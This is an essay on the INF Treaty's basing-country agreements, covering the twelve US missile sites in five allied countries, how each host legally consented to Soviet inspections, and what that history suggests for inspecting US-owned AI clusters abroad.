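# The INF Treaty's basing-country agreements and the inspection of US-owned AI clusters abroad

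## US missiles on allied soil and why the hosts had to consent

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. President Ronald Reagan and General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. Each side could send inspectors to the other's missile sites, but twelve of the US sites were in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany. None of these five countries was a party to the treaty, so they had to agree separately before Soviet inspectors could enter those sites.

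The same problem could arise with artificial intelligence. US companies own AI clusters (large groups of linked AI chips, usually in one data center, used to train or run AI models) in other countries. If the United States agreed to let a rival state's inspectors visit these clusters, it would be making a promise about another country's territory. No treaty of this kind exists for AI, but one did for missiles, and the governments involved had to work out what role the host countries would play.

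### The missiles and the ban

The US missiles were in Europe because of a decision NATO made in December 1979. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km, which could reach targets all over Western Europe. NATO's two-part response became known as the dual-track decision. As the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains, the allies agreed both to accept new US missiles on their soil and to support US negotiations with Moscow to limit such weapons.

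The United States planned to base two kinds of missile on allied soil. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile, which climbs and then falls along an arc. The other was a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter's history of how the two sides carried out the treaty, gives the planned numbers as 108 Pershing IIs, all for West Germany, and 464 cruise missiles spread over the five countries. The first Pershing IIs arrived in 1983. The treaty ended the cruise missile program before it reached its full size.

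The treaty gave both sides three years to destroy every missile in the range band, along with the launchers, and banned them from building, testing or owning such missiles afterwards. It covered missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. By the end of May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

### The twelve sites

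In a memorandum of understanding attached to the treaty, each government listed what it had at each site on 1 November 1987. The figures below for the nine missile bases, except Molesworth's launcher count, come from the text that the two governments registered with the UN, in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2001). Molesworth's launcher count and the figures for the three supporting sites come from the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research and advocacy group.

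| Country | Site | Function | Missiles declared | Launchers declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Schwäbisch Gmünd | Missile base | 40 Pershing II | 36 |
| West Germany | Neu-Ulm | Missile base | 40 Pershing II | 43 |
| West Germany | Waldheide-Neckarsulm | Missile base | 40 Pershing II | 36 |
| West Germany | Wüschheim | Missile base | 62 cruise | 21 |
| West Germany | Weilerbach | Missile storage | 12 Pershing II | 0 |
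| West Germany | EMC Hausen, Frankfurt | Launcher repair | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | Greenham Common | Missile base | 101 cruise | 29 |
| United Kingdom | Molesworth | Missile base, not yet operational | 18 cruise | 6 |
| Belgium | Florennes | Missile base | 20 cruise | 12 |
| Belgium | SABCA, Gosselies | Missile repair | 16 cruise | 0 |
| Italy | Comiso | Missile base | 108 cruise | 31 |
| Netherlands | Woensdrecht | Missile base | 0 | 0 |

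The total is 457 missiles, of which 429 were at the nine bases. Newspapers at the time printed smaller numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Intermediate-Range Missiles to Be Eliminated* listed 108 Pershing IIs and 256 cruise missiles, 364 in all. The difference between 429 and 364 is mostly spares. Each Pershing base held four, which brings the Pershing count down from 120 to 108. Subtracting the 35 spare cruise missiles and the 18 at unfinished Molesworth from the 309 at the bases leaves 256. Richter notes that in 1987 some members of the West German government were troubled to see an American figure for the Pershing IIs above the official 108.

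In the table, the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* lists 31 launchers at Wüschheim, but the registered text lists 21. The registered text must be right. Each cruise missile launcher carried four missiles, so Wüschheim's 48 missiles, excluding spares, needed twelve launchers. The nine declared spare launchers bring that to 21. With 21 at Wüschheim, the nine bases had 214 launchers, which matches the total in both copies.

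The row for Woensdrecht looks odd because the Dutch base had no missiles or launchers. The treaty defined a basing country as a state, other than the two parties, where missiles, launchers or their support structures "were located at any time after November 1, 1987". On the declared figures, the Netherlands barely fits that definition, if it fits at all. But the right to inspect covered every base listed in the memorandum, including empty ones, and Woensdrecht was listed. Gosselies is also unusual, because the site open to Soviet inspectors there was a plant owned by SABCA, a private Belgian aircraft company.

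Published counts of all the US sites, at home and abroad, disagree. Richter gives 34 for the first declaration, but his own breakdown of nine bases and 24 supporting facilities adds up to 33, which matches the number of US entries in the memorandum. Those 33 entries cover only 25 separate places, because some places are listed more than once. The Pueblo depot in Colorado, for example, appears five times, under different missiles and different kinds of work. When the two governments updated their data on 1 June 1988, the United States declared 31 sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US inspectors' official history. It is unclear why the number fell.

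The better figure to use is 31 sites, because the inspectors planned their work around it. The State Department (2001) also gives 31, but its fact sheet places all of them "in the U.S.", which cannot be right if the same sheet also mentions sites in five allied countries. Twelve of the 31 were in Western Europe, a count that is not disputed, and the other 19 were in the United States.

### Why a US promise was not enough

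Article XI of the treaty, in the Reagan Library (1987) text, gave each side the right to inspect on the other's territory and "within the territories of basing countries". The United States and the Soviet Union wrote that provision, but neither governed basing countries such as Belgium, so inspections there required the host's consent.

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. An outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to create one and the state accepts it expressly and in writing (Article 35). A right requires only the state's assent, which others may presume until it indicates otherwise (Article 36). Having to admit Soviet officers was plainly an obligation, so silence from the Belgian or Dutch government would not have been enough. The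 United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. US governments have nonetheless long treated most of it as a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty.

Even without the Vienna Convention, the inspectors would have needed the host's consent, because a state's officials may not exercise its authority on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, stated this rule forcefully in the 1927 *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. A Soviet colonel who measures missile canisters at Florennes and signs a report on them is acting for the Soviet state in Belgium, as is the crew that flies him there in a Soviet government aircraft.

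The United States could not simply invite inspectors onto the bases it ran abroad, because a foreign base remains the host's territory. Belgium had allowed US forces to use Florennes for the defense of NATO, and it is hard to read that as permission to bring in officers from the Soviet Union, the state NATO was defending against. Even if the United States could have admitted inspectors to the base itself, they still had to land at a Belgian airport, cross the Belgian border and travel on Belgian roads or through Belgian airspace. Gosselies, another inspection site, had no US base.

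If a host had refused entry to Soviet inspectors, the United States would have been in breach of the treaty for failing to provide access it had no power to grant, while the host, having promised Moscow nothing, would have broken no promise. Richter likewise points out that only the two parties were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty, because the United States had insisted on a bilateral one, yet they could not do so without the consent of other countries.

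The five host countries therefore gave their consent in separate documents. On 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed, they signed the Basing Country Agreement with the United States. According to the note published with its text in *Belgium-Federal Republic of Germany-Italy-Netherlands-United Kingdom-United States* (2017), they confirmed in the agreement that they would permit the inspections. Each also made an agreement with the Soviet Union through an exchange of notes, a pair of diplomatic letters that together bind both sides.

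### What the hosts were letting in

How much the hosts agreed to depended on the type of inspection. *INF Closeout Inspections*, a chapter of the US inspectors' official history available from the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes five types, three of which applied across Western Europe.

In the baseline inspections, which came first, each side could visit the other's declared sites and check the inventory against what was there. These took place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty entered into force, from 1 July to 29 August 1988. Missile production plants were exempt, but none were in Western Europe. Soviet teams carried out 31 baseline inspections at 21 places, because some US depots counted as several sites.

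A close-out inspection confirmed that work with the banned missiles had permanently ended at a site. The inspected party (in Western Europe, the United States) had to give 30 days' notice that it was closing the site. It had to remove the missiles and launchers, destroy any structures built for them, and stop all related work, including training and repair. The inspecting party, the Soviet Union, then had 60 days from the scheduled closing date to inspect the site. If it did not, the site still counted as closed. In practice, both sides inspected every site that the other announced as closed. If a site was already empty before July 1988, a single visit served as both baseline and close-out inspection.

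Short-notice inspections were the most demanding for a host, because they went on longest and left the least time to prepare. A team of up to ten landed at the point of entry, the one airport in each basing country through which inspectors had to arrive and leave. Its chief named the site only after landing. The inspected party then had nine hours to get the team there, and the team had 24 hours to inspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*. The choice of site was less of a surprise in Western Europe than in the Soviet Union, where dozens of sites lay within reach of Moscow. Italy had only one possible site, Comiso, and the Netherlands had only Woensdrecht. West Germany had six: four bases, a repair site and a storage site, according to both the memorandum and a US spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Team in W. Germany*.

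The treaty set a yearly quota for short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five:

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 60 + 75 + 50 = 185.

That total assumes that quota years ran from June to May, as the US inspectors counted them. Article XI(5) sets the quota "per calendar year", which fits awkwardly with a treaty that took effect on 1 June.

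The same paragraph contains the only limit that appears to have been written for the hosts' benefit. Neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota in any one basing country. West Germany, for example, could receive at most ten Soviet short-notice inspections a year at the start, then seven (half of 15, rounded down), then five. Over the 13 years, the maximum for a single country was 90 inspections (30 + 35 + 25).

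The limit applied to each country separately, not to Western Europe as a whole, so the Soviet Union could have used an entire year's quota on ten visits to West Germany and ten to Britain. Article XI also didn't cap visits to a single site, so the empty base at Woensdrecht could in principle have received ten Soviet teams in 1989. Because the quota also covered former bases, the hosts had to be ready for inspectors until 31 May 2001, ten years after the last missile was gone.

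The two remaining types of inspection hardly affected the hosts. Continuous monitoring, in which resident inspectors watched a factory's gates around the clock, took place at only one plant on each side, Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes Soviet inspectors at Magna checking every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. In elimination inspections, the other side watched the weapons being destroyed, which for US weapons happened almost entirely in the United States. The exception was at Hausen, West Germany, where US Army engineers cut up nine Pershing II launchers with acetylene torches in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Under INF Treaty Terms, Starts Dismantling Launchers in W. Germany* reported that these launchers were the only US weapons due for destruction outside the United States.

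### The two inspection bodies

Neither superpower had an organization ready for this work. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create one, and eleven days later the department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA). The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and French and had served as military attaché in Moscow and Paris. About 40 officers and enlisted specialists joined him in temporary offices in Washington in February. Early estimates were that the job would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

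OSIA inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around US ones. Its charter, quoted in the history kept by the Federation of American Scientists, listed all five Western European hosts among the places where it would escort inspectors. The agency covered those countries from a field office in Frankfurt. Its teams met the Soviet inspectors at the airport and arranged their onward travel by air or road to meet the nine-hour limit.

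In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to each set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a permanent communications link. The American center handled only communications, while the Soviet government also put its center in Moscow in charge of inspections. General Major Vladimir Medvedev, who had taken part in the treaty negotiations in Geneva, led the Moscow center. He described his inspectors as mostly senior officers from the missile forces, with some younger translators, and an average age a little over 40.

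Article XIII required the parties to notify each other of every inspection through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. To inspect Comiso or Greenham Common, Moscow had to notify Washington. The treaty gave the Italian and British governments no part in this exchange.

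## Diplomatic and parliamentary records of how consent was given

Most of the evidence for how the five host countries came to accept Soviet inspections comes from what ministers told their parliaments and what the State Department told the US Senate. Diplomatic papers add a little. Nearly all of these officials supported the deal they were presenting, so they may have made the process sound smoother than it was.

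### What the allies knew, and when

Because they had American missiles on their territory, the basing countries could have foreseen as early as October 1986 that Soviet inspectors would want to visit. That month in Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev provisionally agreed on the outline of a missile deal, including on-site inspections of missiles and missile factories. *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations* (Zadra, 1989) reports that US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger briefed NATO's defense ministers at Gleneagles in Scotland ten days after the summit. In the same week, Chancellor Helmut Kohl and Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher of West Germany went to Washington to hear about the summit from Reagan. It is unclear, however, when Washington first asked the basing countries to admit inspectors.

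In Zadra's view, NATO as a body had no direct influence on the talks because the two superpowers kept them strictly bilateral. NATO did have a consultative group in Geneva to follow the talks. West Germany, Britain and Italy had representatives in that group, but Belgium and the Netherlands did not.

The allies could still slow Washington down. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered to remove shorter-range missiles from Europe as well. US Secretary of State George Shultz was inclined to accept, but the European allies held him back, and NATO's foreign ministers did not settle on a worldwide ban until June. That episode was about which missiles the treaty would cover, and it is harder to establish whether the hosts had similar influence over inspections.

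The State Department's report to the Senate, part of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), describes extensive consultation, above all with the five basing countries. According to the report, US officials negotiated the Basing Country Agreement in parallel with the treaty. Hansard, the official record of British parliamentary debates, shows that David Mellor, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 30 November 1987 that there had been "regular and close consultations", including on the details of verification.

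The Italian government went further in the bill that Foreign Minister Giulio Andreotti sent to the upper house, Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica dell'Accordo tra gli Stati Uniti da una parte e il Belgio* (1988). It told senators that the Inspection Protocol itself took account of the positions and needs of the five basing countries. If so, the hosts helped to shape a text to which they were not parties. The government gave no example, but a plausible one is the rule that inspectors must respect the laws of the country they are inspecting in, since it protects a host as much as a superpower.

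On 26 October 1987 Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Soviet Communist Party, told Genscher that the treaty was practically finished, though a few problems remained. *Gespräch des Bundesministers Genscher mit dem Ersten Stellvertretenden Abteilungsleiter* (Heyken, 1987), the German note of their talk, records 50 minutes of discussion on strategic weapons, chemical weapons, German-Soviet relations and Gorbachev's reforms. It does not record either man raising Soviet inspections in West Germany. Bonn may simply have been dealing with the matter through Washington.

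Zadra writes that the superpowers settled their remaining differences in November, especially those over verification. Shultz stopped in Brussels on 25 November to tell the allies that an agreement was close. On 11 December, he and the five foreign ministers signed the Basing Country Agreement there, alongside a NATO meeting. The plan to exchange separate notes with Moscow predated the signing. When Mellor answered questions on 30 November, a member of Parliament asked to see the British notes, and Mellor promised to publish them after the exchange.

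It is unclear who drafted the joint agreement. The Belgian government told its parliament that the documents had been worked out in consultation with the allies concerned. The wording of the annex on inspectors' legal privileges, printed in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen de Verenigde Staten van Amerika en het Koninkrijk België* (1988), offers some clues. Its five paragraphs match five of the eight in the superpowers' own annex almost word for word. Two of the three missing paragraphs dealt with inspectors who lived beside a factory, and no such factory stood in Western Europe. The third provided for US-Soviet consultations about abuse of the privileges.

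The drafters evidently shortened the US-Soviet text. The United States is the most likely source of the shortened version, because it was the only one of the six governments that had negotiated the original.

The notes also followed a common model. In the British note, in UK Treaty Series (1991), and the Dutch one, in Tractatenblad's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1988), each government opens by endorsing the treaty and describing itself as "a strong supporter of balanced and verifiable measures of arms control" (in Dutch in the second note). The State Department called all five sets of notes identical.

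This uniformity makes it hard to tell which host asked for what. Ministers' explanations at home are the best guide to their priorities. The Italian government highlighted its power to vet the list of inspectors. British ministers stressed sovereign rights and obedience to British law. The Belgian government wanted to stay out of quarrels between the superpowers.

### A two-party treaty and the German Pershings

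Washington's insistence on a bilateral treaty grew out of a dispute over British and French nuclear weapons. For years Soviet negotiators had wanted to count these weapons as if they were American. According to the State Department's report, Washington rejected this and held from the start that the treaty would neither include nor affect third countries' weapons. A treaty between two parties that covered only their own missiles excluded the British and French forces.

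The host countries also had reasons to favor staying outside the treaty. The Belgian government named the exclusion of third countries' nuclear forces as one of the alliance's essential aims, and Britain had its own nuclear force to protect. This evidence suggests that Washington did not keep the five governments out of the treaty against their wishes.

West Germany was the awkward case because it owned missiles of its own. Its 72 Pershing 1As were older and shorter-ranged than the American Pershing IIs. They carried American nuclear warheads under a dual-key arrangement, so neither country could use them alone. The treaty classed the Pershing 1A as a missile with a range of 500 to 1,000 km, which meant the United States would have to destroy its own Pershing 1As, but West Germany could keep its missiles because it was not a party to the treaty.

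Moscow had good reason to object, because American nuclear warheads could have stayed in West Germany after the ban on a type of missile that both superpowers had given up. On 23 July 1987 the Soviet government offered to give up all its missiles in the range band, in Asia as well as Europe, if the deal included the German Pershings. The State Department describes the demand more narrowly, as one about the American warheads. The narrower version fits a bilateral treaty better, because the warheads belonged to one of the two parties. It would still have decided the future of a German weapon, since a Pershing 1A was of little use without its warhead.

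In early June Bonn decided to keep the Pershing 1As out of any agreement. But on 26 August Kohl's government announced that it would dismantle them once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all their own missiles under the treaty. On 2 September Washington agreed to withdraw the Pershing 1A warheads.

The two superpowers then built a timetable around Kohl's condition. They agreed to finish destroying their intermediate-range missiles by mid-May 1991, 15 days before the treaty's deadline. Kohl's condition would then be met, and the German-American program would end. The United States could take home the reentry vehicles (the nose sections that carry the warheads) and destroy them under the treaty's ordinary procedures in the remaining days. With this timetable, the treaty did not have to mention the German missiles.

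The State Department told the Senate that Kohl's decision was unilateral and "completely separate from the Treaty". This is legally accurate, since Bonn signed nothing with Moscow about the Pershings, and Moscow had no treaty clause to invoke if a later chancellor changed his mind. But it leaves out the political pressure on Bonn. Zadra reports that Washington pressed Bonn to accept the link, which is the clearest case in these records of the United States pressuring a host country.

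A public promise was enough to deal with the missiles West Germany owned, because it could scrap them by itself. Inspections required more, because an announcement by Kohl could not give a Soviet officer immunity from German courts or commit the Soviet Union to respecting German law.

### Two layers of consent

The Basing Country Agreement between the hosts and Washington allowed the United States to keep its promise of access, and set out how the hosts would work with the US officials running each visit. The Soviet Union had not signed that agreement and owed the hosts nothing under it, so the hosts exchanged separate notes with Moscow.

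The notes gave Italy a promise from the Soviet Union itself. With only the agreement of 11 December, Italy would have had to complain to Washington and ask it to take the matter up with Moscow if, for example, a Soviet inspector on his way to Comiso had photographed an Italian air base. According to the Italian bill, each host undertook to admit the inspectors and grant them immunities, while the Soviet Union undertook to observe the host's laws and make its inspectors keep to the Inspection Protocol. Mellor likewise told the Commons that the British notes gave the Soviet Union the right to inspect Greenham Common and Molesworth, and that in return it agreed to comply with British laws and procedures (Hansard, 1988).

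In the Dutch exchange of notes, for example, the foreign ministry told the Soviet embassy in The Hague on 18 December 1987 that it was willing to grant the inspection rights once it had received a guarantee of strict compliance with the protocol. The embassy gave the guarantee in a reply of the same date. Both sides added that their agreement did not affect the obligations that the United States and the Soviet Union had exclusively to each other.

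The Belgian government explained its position in its bill to approve the agreements, Kamer van Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van volgende Internationale Akten* (1988). It argued that the sites open to inspection in Belgium were under American control, so the Soviet Union should address its requests to the United States. It considered Belgium an "interested third party" that made the visits possible, and did not want to be drawn into disputes over obligations the superpowers had agreed between themselves.

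Belgium's government presented its place outside the US-Soviet channel as an advantage. If Soviet inspectors at Florennes had claimed that a missile was missing, the United States, not Belgium, would have had to answer the claim.

Some British peers wondered whether the different documents had the same legal standing. Lord Kennet, the most persistent questioner, pointed out in February 1988 that the US Senate would not vote on the Basing Country Agreement. Reagan had asked the senators to consent to the INF Treaty but had sent them the agreement only for their information. According to Hansard (1988), Lord Trefgarne answered for the government that the agreement and the notes were both international treaties, and that each party could decide how to approve them. Unlike the US Senate, the Dutch, German, Italian and Belgian legislatures all received bills to approve the agreement.

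### Approval at home

The Basing Country Agreement required each party to approve it under its own constitution and to notify all the others. The table gives the notification dates, taken from the Tractatenblad issue of 28 June 1988, and the steps each host country took at home.

| Host | Notes exchanged with the Soviet Union | Main domestic steps | Approval notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 18 December 1987 | Law of 7 April 1988 | 25 April 1988 |
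| United Kingdom | 21 December 1987 | Act of 9 February 1988; votes on immunity order, 14 and 26 April 1988 | 10 May 1988 |
| Italy | 29 December 1987 | Bill of 18 January 1988 | 31 May 1988 |
| Belgium | 19 February 1988 | Bill of 14 June 1988 | Not by 1 June 1988; applied provisionally |
| West Germany | 4 May 1988 | Law of 29 April 1988; ordinance of 30 May 1988 | 31 May 1988 |

The United States gave its own notice on 1 June, the day Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the documents that brought the INF Treaty into force.

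The Dutch were the first to complete their consent. Their constitution required parliament to approve both the agreement and the notes before either could bind the country. Parliament approved them in a single law, with a separate article for each. The lower house's debate fills 20 pages of the official record. The upper house took up the bill on 5 April, and the law is dated 7 April. The approval applied only to the Netherlands itself, not to the Caribbean parts of the kingdom.

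Italy also put both layers into one bill, which Andreotti presented jointly with seven other ministers. They told the Senate that the inspections would affect only Comiso, and that in the ten years after the missiles had gone, Soviet inspectors would return only if they suspected forbidden activity there. The second assurance was not quite right, because the treaty let the Soviet Union use its short-notice quota without giving a reason.

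West Germany waited for the Bundestag, its lower house, before exchanging notes with Moscow, while the other four hosts exchanged notes first and then went to their parliaments. The West German government attached a draft of the notes to a bill that approved the Basing Country Agreement and authorized the government to bring the notes into force by ordinance, a regulation that needed no further vote.

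Such a power could have been open-ended. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee raised no constitutional objection, on condition that the Bundestag amended the article granting the power. *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1988) recommended a version that let the government put into force only an agreement matching the draft it had already shown to parliament. The government also had to state in its explanation of the law that it would use the power for nothing else. The law was dated 29 April, the exchange followed on 4 May, and the ordinance followed on 30 May. Gesetzblatt der DDR (1990), the East German law gazette, lists the same three dates.

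The Bundestag moved quickly, holding the first reading on 14 April, and the foreign affairs committee finished its work on 20 April. Because the government had marked the bill as especially urgent, the subcommittee on disarmament skipped its usual review. The committee's recommendation was unanimous, though the Greens, who had grown out of the protest movements of the 1970s and early 1980s, consented with "some reservations", which the committee did not set out in its report. Petra Kelly, a founder of the party and a leading campaigner against the missiles, was one of the four members who signed the report.

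### How Belgium took part without a vote

Under its own terms, the agreement should not have entered into force on 1 June. Article VII required notification by all the parties, and Belgium had not given it. The Belgian government did not send its bill to parliament until 14 June.

The Dutch gazette records that Belgium had declared it would apply the agreement provisionally from the moment the superpowers exchanged their instruments of ratification. Article VII did not mention provisional application, but Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree to act on a treaty before it formally binds them. The other governments seem to have accepted Belgium's declaration in place of a notice of approval, since the Dutch gazette and the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991) both give 1 June as the date of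 entry into force.

The declaration in the Dutch gazette covers only the Basing Country Agreement. Belgium's notes with Moscow were in the same unapproved bill as the agreement, so their legal basis in June 1988 is less certain.

Domestic politics probably explains the delay. Belgium held a general election on 13 December 1987, two days after its foreign minister had signed the agreement, and the parties took until May to form a government. On 7 April the foreign minister asked the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, for its opinion. The council replied on 30 May, two days before the treaty took effect, which left almost no time to pass the law.

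The council was concerned that Belgians would be subject to rules that had not been published in Belgium, though it did not object to admitting inspectors. A treaty could bind individual Belgians only after publication in the official gazette. But the Belgian-Soviet notes defined the inspectors' rights by referring to Article XI of the INF Treaty and to the Inspection Protocol, and Belgium was not a party to either. Citizens would have learned very little if only the notes had been published.

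The council wanted the gazette to carry Article XI and the annex on privileges together with Belgium's own agreements, because the immunity rules could affect people in Belgium. If a Soviet inspector had injured a Belgian cyclist, for example, the annex could have prevented Belgian courts from hearing the case, even though it belonged to a treaty between two other countries. The council also wanted a published notice that the United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged ratifications, since Belgium's obligations depended on that exchange. The minister's representative agreed to the publication of the treaty rules.

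### Immunity and objections in the British Parliament

The British government could ratify the agreements without a vote in Parliament, though by convention it laid treaties before Parliament first. It did need a statute for British courts to recognize the inspectors' immunity, because only Parliament could change domestic law.

The British government had already written a suitable bill for the Stockholm agreement of 1986, under which European states could send observers and inspectors to one another's military exercises. On 10 December 1987, two days after the INF Treaty was signed, the minister in charge told the Commons that he would explain how the bill could also serve the new treaty (Hansard, 1987). It became the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Privileges and Immunities) Act 1988* on 9 February. The Act gave immunity to the Stockholm inspectors and let the government extend it to inspectors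 under other arms control agreements through an Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation. Both houses had to approve each order. They voted on the legal status of Soviet inspectors in Britain but never on whether to admit them.

The Lords debate on 14 April, recorded in Hansard (1988), lasted about a quarter of an hour. Lord Mayhew supported the order but expected the inspections to be "somewhat farcical", since the Americans would hardly leave a missile behind after declaring that they had removed them all. Lord Kennet argued that because Britain kept its own nuclear force to deter the Soviet Union, and the treaty would change the Soviet arsenal, Britain needed to know for itself whether the SS-20s had gone. Under the treaty it would have to rely on what Washington chose to tell it. Kennet did not expect the Americans to lie, but he thought that this dependence infringed British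 sovereignty and would be harder to undo in later treaties.

Lord Glenarthur replied for the government that the treaty was bilateral and that the missiles belonged to the two superpowers alone. He said that inspectors from seven basing countries, East and West, would complicate matters for no benefit. Kennet objected that he had proposed only that one person, chosen by NATO, accompany the American inspectors.

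Kennet had the stronger argument in this exchange. Ownership of the missiles explains why Britain had no automatic right to inspect, but not why it did not need the information. When Kennet complained on another occasion of a "superpower monopoly" of verification information, Lord Trefgarne pointed out, according to Hansard, that Britain could join the escort for Soviet inspectors on its soil and ask for a briefing afterwards. Those arrangements would inform the British government about American missiles in Berkshire, but Kennet was worried about Soviet missiles.

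The Commons took up the order on 26 April. Most of the debate in Hansard (1988) was about whether NATO's plans for new air-launched and short-range weapons would undermine the treaty, rather than the order itself. No speaker wanted to keep the inspectors out, but a few asked what Britain could do if one misbehaved.

Michael McNair-Wilson, whose constituency included Greenham Common, asked about an inspector whom another NATO country had expelled for spying. Mellor replied that Moscow had to remove at once any inspector to whom the United States or Britain objected. But under the agreement, a host could object to a listed inspector only if that person had committed an offense in, or been expelled from, the host country or the United States, so Britain could not object because of an expulsion by Belgium, for example.

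Tam Dalyell, a Labour member, asked how customs officers would enforce the ban on prohibited goods. Early in the debate Mellor told him that Britain could exercise its normal controls, but at the end Mellor said there was no power to search the inspectors, who would in effect be diplomats during their stay. George Robertson, speaking for Labour, had found a rule that let inspectors travel up to 50 km from a site for leisure, and he joked about Red Army officers in the pubs of southern England. Mellor said the rule applied only to inspectors stationed permanently at a factory.

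Jeremy Corbyn, also Labour, came closest to questioning the hosts' position itself. He argued that Britain had to grant these immunities only because it had American bases, and asked what the government was doing to secure British inspection of them. He received no answer. Mellor spent much of his reply attacking Labour's defense policy and was still speaking when the 90 minutes allotted for debate ran out. The House approved the order without a recorded vote.

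### How free the hosts were to refuse

Each host could legally have refused, but by the time any parliament considered the matter, Reagan and Gorbachev had signed a treaty that named the hosts' territory as open to inspection. A refusal would have meant one small or medium-sized ally blocking the first agreement to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles.

Events moved quickly and left little time to reconsider. When asked why the Commons should act before the US Senate had voted, Mellor said that the treaty would take effect as soon as the leaders exchanged ratifications, and that there would be no parliamentary time later. McNair-Wilson told the same debate that American officers had shown him around Greenham Common earlier in the year, when cabins for the Soviet aircrews were already under construction. The cover sheet of the German committee's report lists "none" under "Alternatives".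 The heading is routine in Bundestag papers, but in this case there was almost no alternative.

Haste does not prove pressure, though. Legislators who had spent years opposing the missiles were glad to see them go, and those who had supported them could say that their firmness had worked. Most objectors in Britain wanted more disarmament or more inspection. After Reykjavik, Kohl worried that removing the missiles would weaken the American commitment to defend Western Europe, but that was a doubt about the treaty, and Soviet visits to Neu-Ulm were a small matter by comparison.

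Two clauses in the Basing Country Agreement are also some evidence of real bargaining. One barred the United States from agreeing, without the hosts' consent, to changes in the inspection rules that directly affected them. The other committed the United States to use its own treaty rights to protect the hosts' rights if they asked. The Soviet Union had no reason to demand either clause, and the United States had little reason to volunteer them. Most likely the hosts asked for them, or American negotiators offered them because they expected the hosts to ask.

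Public records give only limited evidence of whether the five basing countries consented under American pressure. A minister who had given way to such pressure would not have told his parliament so while asking for its approval. Identical terms for all five countries could equally have come from joint negotiation or from a single take-it-or-leave-it draft. A threat, or a refusal later withdrawn, would more likely appear in confidential messages between Washington and the five governments.

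Of the host countries, Belgium came closest to not being ready. As far as the published record shows, nobody proposed delaying the treaty for Belgium. The Belgian government took on the obligations and asked its parliament for consent two weeks later.

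## What the treaty texts required of each side

Each Soviet visit to a missile site in Western Europe involved three governments, and no single document bound all three. One government could hold another only to promises made in a document that both had accepted.

| Who made the promise | To whom | What it promised | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | Access to the listed sites, including those in host countries | INF Treaty and Inspection Protocol |
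| Soviet Union | United States | To inspect only as the protocol allowed | Inspection Protocol |
| Host | United States | To permit the inspections and help them run on time | Basing Country Agreement |
| United States | Host | Notice of each visit, and use of US treaty rights on the host's behalf | Basing Country Agreement |
| Host | Soviet Union | The inspection rights set out in the protocol | Exchange of notes |
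| Soviet Union | Host | Strict compliance with the protocol | Exchange of notes |

### Between the hosts and Washington

The Basing Country Agreement, as printed in the UK Treaty Series, has seven articles and an annex. In Article I, the host countries accepted that Soviet inspections "may take place" on their territory and agreed to help the United States carry out its treaty obligations there.

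Two further paragraphs limited that consent. Article I(3) let each host keep enforcing its own laws against anyone who entered the country, except where it had agreed otherwise. Article I(4) bound the hosts only to those obligations in the treaty and protocol that they had expressly accepted. If Washington and Moscow had later agreed to let inspectors into a British radar station, Britain would not have had to admit them.

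Article I(5) kept the United States "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for US facilities in the host countries. This gave Belgium the distance it wanted from superpower disputes.

The hosts also needed the American promise, in the same paragraph, to use US treaty rights on their behalf, because they had no such rights of their own. For example, only the United States could demand consultations with the Soviet Union about an inspector who had abused his immunity, so West Germany would have had to ask the United States to do it. But the United States could use only the rights it had, so the promise would not have helped a host that wanted something the protocol did not provide.

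The hosts' practical duties closely followed American ones. The State Department's analysis for the Senate, in the White House message, says the hosts' undertakings corresponded to those of the United States in the treaty. The hosts' deadlines left Washington time to meet its own. The protocol, printed in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), gave the United States 20 days to respond to a Soviet list of inspectors, and the hosts had to send Washington their objections within 15. The United States had to ensure that inspectors received visas within 30 days, so the hosts had to issue them within 25. A host that wanted to change its point of entry had to give Washington six months' notice, because Washington had to give Moscow five.

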